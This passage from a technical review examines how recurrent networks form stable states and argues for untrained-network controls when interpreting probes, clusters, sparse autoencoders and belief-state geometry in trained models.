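With w = 8, this is the unit from the earlier examples. When the input x is 0, the state 0.5 is a fixed point for every w, because the total input there is w/2 − w/2 = 0. The slope of the map at that point is w/4. When w is below 4, the slope is below 1 and every starting state converges to 0.5. When w rises above 4, states near 0.5 move away from it, and two new stable states appear, one on either side. This change is called a pitchfork bifurcation.

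| Recurrent weight w | Stable states while reading 0s | Factor by which a small difference near a stable state shrinks per 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 (slower than exponential) |
| 4.4 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.14 and 0.86 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.02 and 0.98 | 0.17 |

Suppose one history is a 1 followed by ten 0s and another is eleven 0s. At w = 3, the two states are less than 0.06 apart, and further 0s bring them closer. At w = 8, if the unit starts at 0, they stay about 0.96 apart no matter how many 0s follow. The suffix then no longer determines the state, and the difference that remains is the one needed for the task.

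Increasing the weight isn't enough to produce two stable states, because the threshold also has to become more negative. At w = 5, two stable states exist only for thresholds between about −2.66 and −2.34, and at w = 8 only between about −5.07 and −2.93. If the threshold leaves this range, one of the stable states merges with the unstable point between them and both vanish.

The starting point also makes this change hard to learn by gradient descent. With w = 0.5, each 0 multiplies the influence of an earlier 1 by at most 0.125, so after twenty 0s the influence is at most about 10⁻¹⁸, and the training signal that would raise w is just as small. Examples with short gaps give a usable signal, and each increase in w makes somewhat longer gaps learnable.

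Other automata require different changes. For parity, the map for 0 needs two stable states, one for "even" and one for "odd", and the map for 1 must swap them. A network that reads only 1s must therefore alternate between two regions, so its map for 1 needs an attracting cycle of length two.

### Saddle points and counting

A saddle point is a fixed point that attracts states along some directions and repels them along others. In 1999, Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman trained Elman networks on strings of a's followed by equally many b's. They reported that the networks learned to count by moving their state toward an attracting fixed point during the a's and away from a saddle point during the b's, at matching rates.

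A single number u can illustrate the mechanism. It starts at 1, halves with each a and doubles with each b. After five a's, u is 1/32. After three b's it is 1/4, and after five it is 1 again, so the string is complete. The map for b can still contract along its other directions, which clears out information that the count doesn't need. This combination of expansion and contraction makes the fixed point a saddle.

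A shared suffix now pushes states apart. After aaaaa and aaaa, the values of u are 1/32 and 1/16, which differ by 1/32. If both histories continue with bbb, the values become 1/4 and 1/2, and the difference is eight times larger. Expansion also magnifies errors. After ten a's, u is about 0.001, so noise of that size would make the count unreliable. A logistic unit's slope is at most 1/4, so it needs a recurrent weight of about 8 to double a difference.

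### Low-rank changes to random connections

Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, found that a network can get new dynamics without rebuilding its weights. They wrote the trained recurrent matrix as the random starting matrix plus a change, V = V₀ + ΔV in the notation used here, and studied ΔV.

Their networks had 256 tanh units and random starting weights with standard deviation g/√N, where g sets the strength of the initial connections. They used three tasks from neuroscience:

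- In the flip-flop task, the network receives pulses on two channels and has to report the sign of the last pulse on each.
- In the context-dependent decision task, it receives two noisy signals and a cue, and has to report whether the signal picked out by the cue was positive or negative on average.
- In the delayed-discrimination task, it receives two pulses with a pause between them and has to report which was larger.

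When g = 0, the network has no recurrent connections before training. In the simulations, each step then halves the old state before adding the input, so the untrained network is a fast contraction. After training, it could hold the signs of the last pulses.

In every task, ΔV was close to a matrix of low rank, although nothing in the training procedure restricted its rank. A matrix of rank R is a sum of R simple parts, each of which reads the state along one direction and writes the result along another. Schuessler and colleagues kept only the largest R parts of ΔV and measured the task error again. When training started from g = 0, the error fell to about zero with R = 2 for the flip-flop task, 4 for the decision task and 6 for the discrimination task. When it started from random connections, between 2 and 10 parts brought the error below 5% of its initial value.

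To explain this, they analysed a linear network that has to turn a constant input into a fixed output value ẑ. If m is the vector of input weights and u the vector of readout weights, the output is uᵀ(I − V)⁻¹m. Gradient descent then works as follows:

1. With no starting connections, the first change to V is proportional to ẑ u mᵀ. This reads activity along the input direction m and writes it along the output direction u, so it has rank one.
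2. With random starting connections, the two directions become Bm and Bᵀu, where B = (I − V₀)⁻¹. Bm is the pattern of activity that the input produces after circulating through the random connections. The change still has rank one.
3. Other directions grow later and more slowly, and the network solves the task before they matter.

The random connections amplify the learned change because the change is aligned with them. To first order, the training time is proportional to (1 − g²)² and the size of the final change to 1 − g². At g = 0.6, the network needs about 41% of the training time and 64% of the change that it needs at g = 0. If one then shuffles the entries of V₀ while keeping ΔV, the theory predicts that about 35% of the initial error returns. Shuffling also did strong damage in the nonlinear networks, except when the starting connections were very weak. The trained solution therefore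 depends on the particular random matrix the network started with, even though that matrix is unrelated to the task.

For strong starting connections, ΔV is small compared with V₀, yet it can cause a bifurcation. For example, in a network with 256 units and g = 0.9, the random weights have a standard deviation of about 0.056. Adding 1.5 times a rank-one matrix that reads and writes along the same direction, with entries of ±1/256, changes each weight by about 0.006, roughly a tenth of a typical weight. By a standard result for large random matrices, the new matrix has one eigenvalue near 1.5, while the others stay within about 0.9 of zero. In the networks of Schuessler and colleagues, an eigenvalue above 1 makes the zero state unstable, so small activity along the chosen direction grows instead of fading, just as the logistic unit leaves the state 0.5 once its weight exceeds 4.

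As a recurrent network gets wider, the weight change from training can vanish while its effect on the dynamics does not, so comparing only the weights before and after training can be misleading. Very wide feed-forward networks have a regime in which the weights change so little that the output is approximately a linear function of the changes, and the hidden features stay as they were. Schuessler and colleagues warn against carrying this over to recurrent networks. The output of their linear network contains a factor that behaves like 1/(1 − λ) for an eigenvalue λ near 1. Raising λ from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles this factor, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by ten. Schuessler and colleagues also relate plateaus in the training curves to transitions in the dynamics, such as the appearance of new fixed points.

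The same pattern appeared in a two-layer LSTM with 256 units per layer, trained to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. The random starting weights plus a rank-10 approximation of each learned change were enough to reach the final accuracy. Truncating the whole weight matrices instead needed more than half of the full rank to reach it. Since this task has much richer input than the other three, it is the best evidence that low-rank changes aren't limited to simple laboratory tasks.

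Pellegrino (2023), in *Low Tensor Rank Learning of Neural Dynamics*, followed the weights during learning, not only at the end. The weights of networks fitted to large-scale recordings from a motor learning task stayed within one fixed low-dimensional subspace throughout learning. The weights of an artificial network trained on the same task did too, and the paper proves bounds on the rank for gradient descent on low-dimensional tasks. The evidence for the brain is weaker than for the artificial network, because the brain's weights were inferred from activity.

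### How much the readout can do alone

Kolen suggested that a recurrent network adapts to its task largely by adjusting its readout. One can test this by freezing one part of the network and training the other.

Schuessler and colleagues trained only the recurrent weights and left the input and output vectors at their random values. Training took longer, and it didn't converge on the delayed-discrimination task when the starting connections were weak, but the results were otherwise similar. So a network can learn these tasks without changing its readout.

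Echo state networks train only their output weights. Tepper reports that an echo state network could not fully learn a grammar-prediction task with dependencies over variable delays, and suggests that the shift towards such networks may be premature. A network with fading memory should fail on this kind of task. But a trained recurrent matrix is not always better. Farkas and Crocker describe simulations in which Stefan Frank used an echo state network to generalize to novel sentences better than the Elman network did. Large Elman networks had overfitted that task, and the echo state network has far fewer weights to fit.

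Kolen's suggestion leaves out the middle case, in which only the input weights are trained. Frank and Jacobsson (2010), in *Sentence-processing in echo state networks*, start from the finding that an echo state network generalizes better on sentences if its input weights are adjusted to the training data. The recurrent weights stay random, so only the shifts w_s change. These shifts would have to change for words of the same category to have similar effects, and they can change without altering how fast the network forgets.

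Kolen's suggestion therefore holds up well for sequences determined mostly by recent symbols, such as the laser data. It fails for the recursive language and for any task that requires memory that does not fade, because no readout can recover a distinction once the maps have shrunk it below the noise.

### Clusters that match the states of an automaton

If training builds stable regions and connects them correctly, the hidden states should group by the state of the underlying automaton. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, using 59 regular languages, the kind that finite automata recognize. Most came from randomly generated automata, and the largest automaton had 12 states. For each language they trained Elman networks with tanh or rectified linear units, LSTMs and GRUs, in three sizes. The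 analysis covers the 1,350 of 1,416 networks that reached at least 80% accuracy.

They ran each network on 2,000 validation strings alongside the smallest correct automaton, and labelled each of roughly 10,000 network states with the automaton's state at the same point. They then clustered the network states without using the labels, and scored each cluster by its ambiguity, which is the entropy of its labels scaled to run from 0 to 1. For example, if the automaton has four states, and 90% of a cluster's members belong to one of them and 10% to another, the cluster's ambiguity is about 0.23. A clustering is perfect if every cluster has an ambiguity of 0.

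| K-means clusters per automaton state | Average ambiguity, weighted by cluster size | Networks with a perfect clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 49 of 1,350 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 209 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 432 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 783 |

Using one cluster per automaton state almost never worked, but logistic regression, which was given the state labels, separated the states perfectly in 91% of the networks. The networks therefore nearly always encoded the automaton's states, but their natural clusters were smaller than those states. Muškardin and colleagues conclude that networks learn automata with redundant states. Part of this redundancy may be suffix order that survived training. A network that splits each automaton state by the latest symbol would have one cluster per transition of the automaton, much like the larger networks that Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained on Reber's grammar.

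Adding clusters also lowers ambiguity trivially, since a cluster with one member is never ambiguous. The clustering method that most often gave perfect results, mean shift with a narrow bandwidth, found 391 clusters on average and up to 1,448, in samples of about 2,500 states. Muškardin and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the finding.

The study has no untrained control group. Its closest substitute is a set of curves that follow networks through training, in which ambiguity fell as accuracy rose, with rank correlations of −0.87 for Elman networks, −0.96 for LSTMs and −0.90 for GRUs. This is good evidence that training improves the match, but it can't be used to determine how much of the final match an untrained network would already have had.

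That amount could be large for the random automata. If each transition leads to a randomly chosen state, two different states of a five-state automaton merge with probability 1/5 at each shared symbol, and after ten shared symbols they have merged in roughly 90% of cases. The last ten symbols then nearly determine the automaton's state, so a network that only sorts by suffix would match the automaton fairly well, given enough clusters. In a 12-state automaton, two states merge within ten shared symbols in only about 58% of cases.

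Tomita 5, a language from the literature, is a much harder test because it depends on parity, so the last few symbols of a long string give no information about the automaton's state. With only 32 clusters, or eight per state, an untrained contracting network should have an ambiguity close to 1 on all but the shortest strings. Using 16 clusters, Muškardin and colleagues extracted a redundant version of the correct automaton from a network trained on this language, a result that sorting by suffix can't explain.

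The clusters also stayed equally unambiguous on strings of 100 to 200 symbols whenever the network remained accurate on them, although training had used strings of at most 15. If the network tracked the automaton with slowly fading traces, its clusters would blur over such lengths, so this result favours the view that it holds each state in a stable region. However, all 59 languages were regular. No finite automaton recognizes the context-free language of strings with equal numbers of a's and b's, so clusters could match it only up to some depth.

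To examine what the starting weights contribute, Muškardin and colleagues also set the weights of Elman networks by hand so that each network implemented its automaton, with one dense cluster per arrow, then added random noise and trained the networks again. DBSCAN, a method that looks for dense regions, found a perfect clustering in 80 of the 95 networks that reached perfect accuracy, with about 25 clusters on average. In networks trained from ordinary random weights, the same settings gave a perfect clustering in only 27% of cases, with about 200 clusters. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, because the second includes networks with accuracy as low as 80%, but the gap suggests that the starting weights still influence how the states are arranged after a network has learned its language.

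## Untrained networks as controls in later research

From 2018 onwards, several groups working on language compared trained networks with untrained ones, as Christiansen and Chater had recommended in 1999. The untrained networks often came close to the trained ones. Contraction explains only some of these results, because many of the studies concern transformers or pooled sentence vectors.

### Random encoders in language processing

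A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations of a network whose own weights stay fixed. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) used probes to compare LSTMs trained on English-to-German translation, language modelling, predicting neighbouring sentences, and reproducing the input. They included an LSTM with random weights as a baseline. The probes predicted each word's part of speech and its category in a formal grammar.

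Bidirectional language models did best on both kinds of label. The untrained LSTM also did strikingly well when the probes had plenty of labelled examples, but this effect disappeared when Zhang and Bowman reduced that data.

Suffix order would produce this pattern. An untrained LSTM with default weights maps each word to its own region of the state space and subdivides that region by the preceding words. With enough examples, a probe can learn each region's label. With few, many regions contain no examples, and trained states have the advantage if they place words with similar roles close together.

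Markovian structure explains the results less well when the probe's input represents a whole sentence. *What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau et al., 2018) reports that an untrained bidirectional LSTM performed quite well on tasks such as sentiment classification and paraphrase detection. Its sentence vector contained each unit's maximum over all positions. Each word is the most recent input at its own position, so this vector can keep a trace of the whole sentence even if the network forgets quickly.

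In one probing task, the classifier had to detect whether a word in a sentence had been replaced. Human judges accepted one altered sentence as natural, but the classifier on the untrained network labelled it as altered. The classifier was probably picking up some regularity in how the researchers chose the replacements, since an untrained network has learned nothing about what makes a sentence odd.

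Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, found that trained sentence encoders gained surprisingly little over random ones. For the random encoders, they combined pretrained word vectors using random projections, random LSTMs and echo state networks, and trained only a classifier on top.

They also replaced the pretrained word vectors with random ones and pooled them without regard to word order. With normally distributed vectors of 300 dimensions, the classifier correctly labelled 62.4% of film reviews and 70.6% of questions to be sorted by type. With 4,096 dimensions, it reached 72.1% and 85.0%. Across ten tasks, the gap between random vectors and the pretrained GloVe vectors ranged from 0.9 to 9.3 points. This encoder has no recurrent state, so contraction played no part in its scores.

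### Probes trained on random labels

A high probe score can also come from the probe. A flexible probe might memorise that "walk" is a verb without using anything the network computed about the sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a test for this. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) sets out how to build one for parts of speech:

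1. Assign a random tag to each distinct word in the vocabulary.
2. Relabel the whole corpus with these tags, so that a word has the same tag everywhere.

One then trains the same kind of probe on the random tags. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes tagged parts of speech about as accurately as probes with a hidden layer, but with higher selectivity. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as a way to judge whether a representation contains the property in question.

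A probe's score on random labels can also depend on the representation it is probing. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. This gap, called selectivity, made it the worst probe in the comparison, but the other experiments pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption behind control tasks that a representation can't contain the answer to a task with random labels.

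This assumption clearly fails for recurrent states. The random tag depends only on the current word, and an untrained contracting network separates its states by the current word. A probe can therefore do well on the control task because of how the network arranges its states, and low selectivity would partly result from architectural bias.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a written chain of reasoning will help a model when researchers copy them into a run where it answers directly. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control for this shortcut gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.

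The score is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. All 50 probes scored higher than the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain their success. In a recurrent network, the corresponding shortcut is the suffix, because a probe that seems to detect a grammatical property may only be reading the last two symbols.

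### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder is a network with one wide hidden layer that learns to reconstruct another model's activations with only a few hidden units active at a time. Researchers call these units latents and hope that each one corresponds to a recognisable concept. To score a latent, they have a language model describe the text that activates it, then test whether the description predicts where the latent is active.

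Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, fitted such autoencoders to Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- a model with every weight matrix redrawn at random, with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept
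- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding

Each autoencoder was trained on 100 million tokens, and 100 latents from each were scored. The trained and random models had similar scores, and the gap was smaller for larger models. Only the version with noisy embeddings stayed near chance. Measures of reconstruction quality followed a similar pattern.

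The latents in the trained and random models differed. Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of the tokens that activate a latent, which is 0 if only one token activates it and 2 bits if four tokens activate it equally. This entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models and generally stayed lower in the random ones. In the largest model before training, one latent responded to the word "trainers" whether it meant coaches, shoes or medical equipment. A latent in the trained version responded to both "Development" and "Authority" in phrases about economic development.

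The random transformers gave mostly single-word latents, which score well because they are easy to describe. Untrained recurrent networks similarly form clusters by latest symbol, but for a different reason. Each transformer layer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, so the embedding of the current token is still present at the last layer. Heap and colleagues suggest that the embeddings already consist of sparse features in overlapping directions, and that random layers preserve or strengthen this structure. Their toy models give some support to both possibilities.

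Their result does not hold everywhere. They cite earlier work in which the same kind of score distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and another study in which autoencoders extracted much more structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. They claim only that a high average score can't establish that the features were learned, and they deny that autoencoders fail to find learned features.

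In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model, mainly Gemma-2-2B, and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, they froze the direction each latent writes to at a random value. In another, they did the same to the encoder, which determines what activates each latent. A less strict version let the directions change during training but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

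| Measure | Fully trained | Randomised baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The 0.79 comes from the softer version, in which training can still change the directions substantially. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that point. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the similarity between two random directions is typically about 0.02, and the best of the autoencoder's 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.1. With fully frozen directions, the explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6, so those two measures reflect some learning. Korznikov and colleagues present the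 results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of autoencoders.

### Testing against a population of random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should test any explanation of a trained network against the same analysis of random networks. It draws on a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found brain regions that seemed to respond, because they had deliberately left out a correction for running thousands of tests at once.

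The paper's test works with any score, such as a probe's accuracy. It compares the trained network's score with the scores of B random versions of the network. The p-value is the number of random versions that score at least as well as the trained network, plus 1, divided by B + 1. With 100 random versions, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01.

| Probe | Comparison with a simple baseline | Comparison with 100 random networks |
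|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, from BERT | Every layer beats guessing by a wide margin | No layer is distinguishable |
| Part of speech, from BERT | Scores are well above those for always choosing the commonest tag | Only the middle layers are better |
| Latitude and longitude of places, from Pythia-160m | Embeddings alone give an R² of about 0.45 | The final layers are better |

The sentiment result is less conclusive than it looks. With ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 reviews, each probe learned from 900 examples, and BERT's layers have 768 units. A linear probe with nearly as many weights as examples overfits easily, which could hide a real benefit of training BERT. Much of the information about sentiment and grammar is already in the words and remains after a pass through random layers, and the paper doesn't conclude that BERT lacks it.

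In the geography test, only the transformer's layers were random, and the embeddings kept their trained values. Passing the embeddings through the random layers lowered the R² to about 0.38. Randomising the embeddings too would have tested whether the whole model had learned any geography, rather than whether its layers added to what the embeddings contained. The same choice arises for recurrent networks. If training has grouped words by category through the input weights, randomising only the recurrent weights could leave those groups in place.

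The paper argues against relying on better methods instead of statistics to solve these problems, because many of the proposed improvements, such as limiting a probe's capacity, are themselves statistical. It also considers random baselines a low bar, since an explanation that beats them may be only one of several incompatible ones that fit the network equally well.

A single random network can be misleading because random networks differ from one another. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) uses geometric objects called directed simplicial complexes to describe the representations of very small networks, and compares the sizes of these complexes before and after training. For one architecture, it uses three random networks and four groups of inputs. Five of the twelve resulting complexes were larger than their trained counterparts, and the sizes varied strongly between random networks. Depending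 on which random network was used, one could conclude that training made the complexes larger or smaller.

Other measures clearly separate trained from random networks. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) compares the local geometry of vision and language models, meaning which inputs each model places close together. The neighbourhoods of random models from different families overlapped by about 0.54 on average, but those of pretrained and random models overlapped by only 0.09 to 0.28, so training had changed the neighbourhoods in every family.

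This is compatible with the probing results. A probe can use a direction in which the states barely vary, but such a direction has little effect on the overall distances that determine neighbourhoods. Training can therefore rearrange a network's states extensively without making much more information available to a probe, so clustering and probing can lead to different conclusions about the same recurrent network.

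### Belief-state geometry

The fractals that researchers have found in networks trained on hidden Markov sources may be the strongest case for geometry that comes from learning. Such a source moves between hidden states and emits symbols that only partly reveal them. An ideal observer assigns each hidden state a probability, called a belief, and updates it after every symbol. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted that a transformer trained to predict the next symbol would contain these beliefs.

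The belief update is itself one map per symbol. Suppose a source has hidden states 0 and 1, stays in its current state with probability 0.9, and emits the symbol that matches its state with probability 0.8. Let b be the observer's probability for state 1. Allowing for a possible switch changes it to

p = 0.1 + 0.8 b

Bayes' rule then gives the new belief:

after a 1: b' = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p))

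after a 0: b' = 0.2p / (0.2p + 0.8(1 − p))

The similarity to a recurrent network is clearest in terms of the log-odds, ℓ = ln(b/(1 − b)). The update becomes

ℓ' = g(ℓ) ± ln 4

with a plus sign after a 1 and a minus sign after a 0. The function g is S-shaped and has a slope of at most 0.8. So both maps are contractions and differ only by a shift, just like the fixed-input maps of an untrained recurrent network.

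An untrained network should therefore reflect the beliefs to some extent, and for this source one can calculate how well. The table gives the share of the variance in b that a linear regression on each set of inputs can explain in the long run.

| Available to the regression | Variance in the belief explained |
|---|---|
| Latest symbol only | 68% |
| State of the untrained unit r' = 0.5r + 0.5x | 96% |
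| Best possible weighted sum of all past symbols | 97% |

A single untrained unit is almost as good as the best weighted sum, so for a source like this one, a high R² between a recurrent network's states and the beliefs is weak evidence of learning. The R² is also nonzero for a random transformer, which still has access to the latest symbol.

Shai and colleagues used a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. Its beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. They recorded the transformer's 64-dimensional residual stream for every input sequence and used linear regression to find the plane that best matched the beliefs. The fractal appeared, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. They ran these controls:

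- They repeated the regression at several stages of training. The fractal emerged gradually, and the error fell.
- They fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, with a similar error.
- They shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, and the regression then mapped every point to the centre of the triangle.

The shuffled control rules out the possibility that a regression can find a fractal in any 64-dimensional data. A random network would also pass this control, since its states depend on the input. Plots from successive stages of the transformer's training are more relevant, and they indicate that the detailed fractal was not there from the start. An untrained contracting network, however, already forms a fractal whose dimension depends on the source, so its plots could start much closer to the final one.

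Their other source is a harder test. It emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and cannot be computed as a weighted sum of them. Distances between the transformer's states matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, against 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. An untrained tanh network with default weights would have trouble with this source, because its units stay near the centre of their range, where they are almost linear.

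In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers and colleagues (2025) extended the finding to LSTMs and to ordinary recurrent networks with four layers. They used Mess3 and three sources whose most compact description requires more than classical probabilities. For each source, the trained networks' activations mapped linearly to the geometry of the most compact description, but not to the geometry of classical Markov approximations. This comparison tests which description of the source best fits a trained network. It does not measure what the architecture contributed before training, which could be large in recurrent networks.

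*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) calls the geometry universal across recurrent networks and transformers. Finding it in such different architectures supports the view that prediction training produces it. Finding it in the recurrent networks alone is less surprising, since their maps resemble the belief update even before training.

The most direct evidence from recurrent networks comes from reinforcement learning. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) tracks the mutual information between a network's hidden state and the ideal beliefs while the network learns to act. The mutual information rose during training, even on histories from a policy that chose its actions at random. The starting value comes from the random network and the input, so only the increase can be attributed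 to training.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) looks for beliefs in a larger language model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by giving it long sequences from hidden Markov sources while its weights stay fixed. The belief state geometry was visibly weaker in the first 250 tokens than over the first 5,000. A network that only sorts by recent symbols would do about equally well in both ranges, so the improvement suggests that the model adapts to the source. The comparison is slightly biased against the early tokens, because most of the positions used to fit the probes came later.

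*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hides a variable with eight states in ordinary-looking text. A probe on the best layer of the model trained on this text had an R² of 0.49 and identified the current state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer. Two control models show why both scores are needed. One had a low R² but still guessed the state better than chance. The other had seen the eight states just as often and could identify the current one after enough tokens, which is possible without a geometry of beliefs. The paper therefore repeats the test on the part of each text before the variable first changes.

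### Random recurrent networks and recordings from the brain

Neuroscientists have compared random recurrent networks with recordings from animals. In 2013, Barak, Sussillo and colleagues studied a task in which monkeys had to compare two vibrations separated by a pause. Schuessler and colleagues later gave their networks the same kind of delayed discrimination task. Some neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex responded steadily to the remembered vibration, but most neurons' responses varied over time.

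Barak and colleagues compared three models with these recordings: a designed memory circuit, a random network in which only the readout was trained, and a random network whose internal connections were also partly trained. The random network with only a trained readout performed the task and matched some aspects of the data surprisingly well. The partly trained network described the data better, though no model matched every feature. Much of the resemblance between brain activity and a trained network can thus come from random recurrent connections. However, their random network was chaotic, so contraction and suffix order do not explain its success.

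The size of the initial weights also affects how close a trained network stays to its random starting point. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) compares the geometry of tanh networks before and after training. In networks with small initial weights, the representation changed completely, from a nearly undistorted copy of the input to tight groups around the class centres. Networks with large initial weights kept most of their random geometry, and a trained network was close to the untrained one from the same random seed.

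A trained recurrent network can resemble its untrained version for different reasons, depending on the size of its initial weights. If the weights start small, the states are already in suffix order, and training may keep that order because the task needs only recent symbols. If they start large, training may barely change the saturated or chaotic units, and the states may not be in suffix order.

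## How to test whether structure in the states was learned

If a network learned the structure in its states, that structure would be absent or weaker without training. The only way to test this is to repeat the measurement on an untrained control that is otherwise as similar as possible. One control is rarely enough, because recent symbols, the architecture, the readout and the scale of the weights can each produce structure, and excluding them takes different controls.

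### A Markov model with as many contexts as clusters

Suppose an analyst divides a trained network's states into M clusters and counts which symbol follows each, as in a neural prediction machine. The simplest control is a variable-length Markov model (VLMM) with M contexts, fitted to the same training sequence and scored on the same test sequence. With an alphabet of A symbols, both predictors have M(A − 1) free next-symbol probabilities. If the VLMM scores as well, a few recent symbols are enough to explain the clusters' performance.

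Comparing the clusters with a VLMM of equal size tests whether they summarize the past economically. To test whether they also hold information that recent symbols lack, it helps to compare them with the best VLMM of any size. On the recursive language, the NPMs that Tiňo and colleagues extracted from trained networks scored 0.51 with as few as 20 regions. The best VLMM with up to 300 contexts scored 0.62, so one with 20 contexts can't have done better.

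Beating a VLMM doesn't show that training produced the structure, since the untrained NPM also beat the best VLMM on the laser sequence. A VLMM can also lose because of badly chosen thresholds, as Tiňo and Dorffner's three months of failed attempts suggest.

Using a network with a deliberately short memory as the control avoids having to tune a different kind of model. *Trainable Quantum-Native Language Models* (2026) describes such controls for language models whose memory is a quantum state. Each control has the same architecture and number of parameters as the full model (655,360 in one configuration), but rebuilds its memory at every step from a fixed starting state and only the last one or two tokens. Another version, with no memory, checks the setup because it must reproduce the plain token frequencies.

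The researchers train every control from scratch rather than truncating the memory of a trained model. A truncated model would run on states that did not occur in training, and some of its loss in accuracy would come from that mismatch. For an Elman network, the equivalent control resets the state before each window of L symbols, in both training and testing. If this network scores as well as the full one, symbols more than L steps back did not improve the full network's score.

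### The same network at its initial weights

The most direct control is the same network before training. The analyst saves the initial weights, runs the same sequences through the untrained network and repeats the whole analysis. The analyst fits new cluster centres or a new probe, since centres fitted to the trained states would put the untrained network at a disadvantage, and also makes every other analysis choice again by the same procedure. For example, Giles and colleagues looked for an automaton that recurred across several ways of dividing the state space, so a control for that study should run the same search on the untrained network.

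The control should use the trained network's own initial weights, because Schuessler and colleagues found that the trained solution depends on the initial random matrix. Pairing each trained network with its untrained version removes the variation between random draws, and running several seeds shows how large that variation is. If the trained network scores higher in all of six pairs, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of about 0.03.

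*Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025) looks for recurring patterns, or chunks, in the hidden activity of recurrent networks, using the same method before and after training. The untrained network's activity was more regular, so treating regularity as a sign of learning would have given the wrong answer. The trained network had more distinct states. The paper's explanation is that training creates new states to separate contexts that contain the same subsequence but need different predictions. An untrained network would also look regular if its states are ordered by input suffix.

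A difference between the trained and untrained networks shows only that training changed something, possibly just the overall size of the activations. If a method finds no difference, another method still might, since methods can respond differently to training. *Analyzing analytical methods* (2020) therefore compares trained and random models of spoken language under each of its analysis methods.

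### Random recurrent weights with a trained readout

The comparison with the initial weights tests only the states. To test whether good performance requires trained recurrence, one can freeze the random input and recurrent weights and train only the readout, as in an echo state network.

*On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing* (2021) does this for a model that predicts whether a student will answer the next question correctly. The model is an LSTM with a linear output layer. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5.

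| Dataset | Fully trained | Only the readout trained |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–10, version a | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 2009–10, version b | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| EdNet | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Random recurrence with a trained readout achieved between 85% and 94% of the full model's improvement over guessing. The paper suggests that the LSTM may mostly be spreading its inputs out in a high-dimensional space, where a linear readout can separate them. It is therefore reasonable to doubt the model's accuracy as evidence of learned structure. But the experiment compared only predictions, so it doesn't show that the trained LSTM's states are meaningless.

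If the random network does much worse, training the input or recurrent weights helped with the task. But a linear readout may miss information that a more flexible one would find, so the random states may still contain the information even if the score is poor.

### The share of the improvement

One can calculate from published scores how much of a trained network's improvement over uniform guessing an untrained model also achieves. Uniform guessing has an NNL of 1. On the laser sequence, the untrained NPM scored 0.17 and the trained network 0.14, improvements of 0.83 and 0.86. The untrained model's share was therefore 0.83/0.86, or 97%. On the recursive language, the scores were 0.68 and 0.52, so the share was 0.32/0.48, or 67%.

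These percentages summarise a comparison of scores. They do not measure what was learned, partly because they depend on which score counts as zero. The table repeats the calculation with the best VLMM's score as zero instead of the score for uniform guessing.

| Zero point | Laser | Recursive language |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 0.83/0.86 = 97% | 0.32/0.48 = 67% |
| Best VLMM | 0.03/0.06 = 50% | −0.06/0.10 = −60% |

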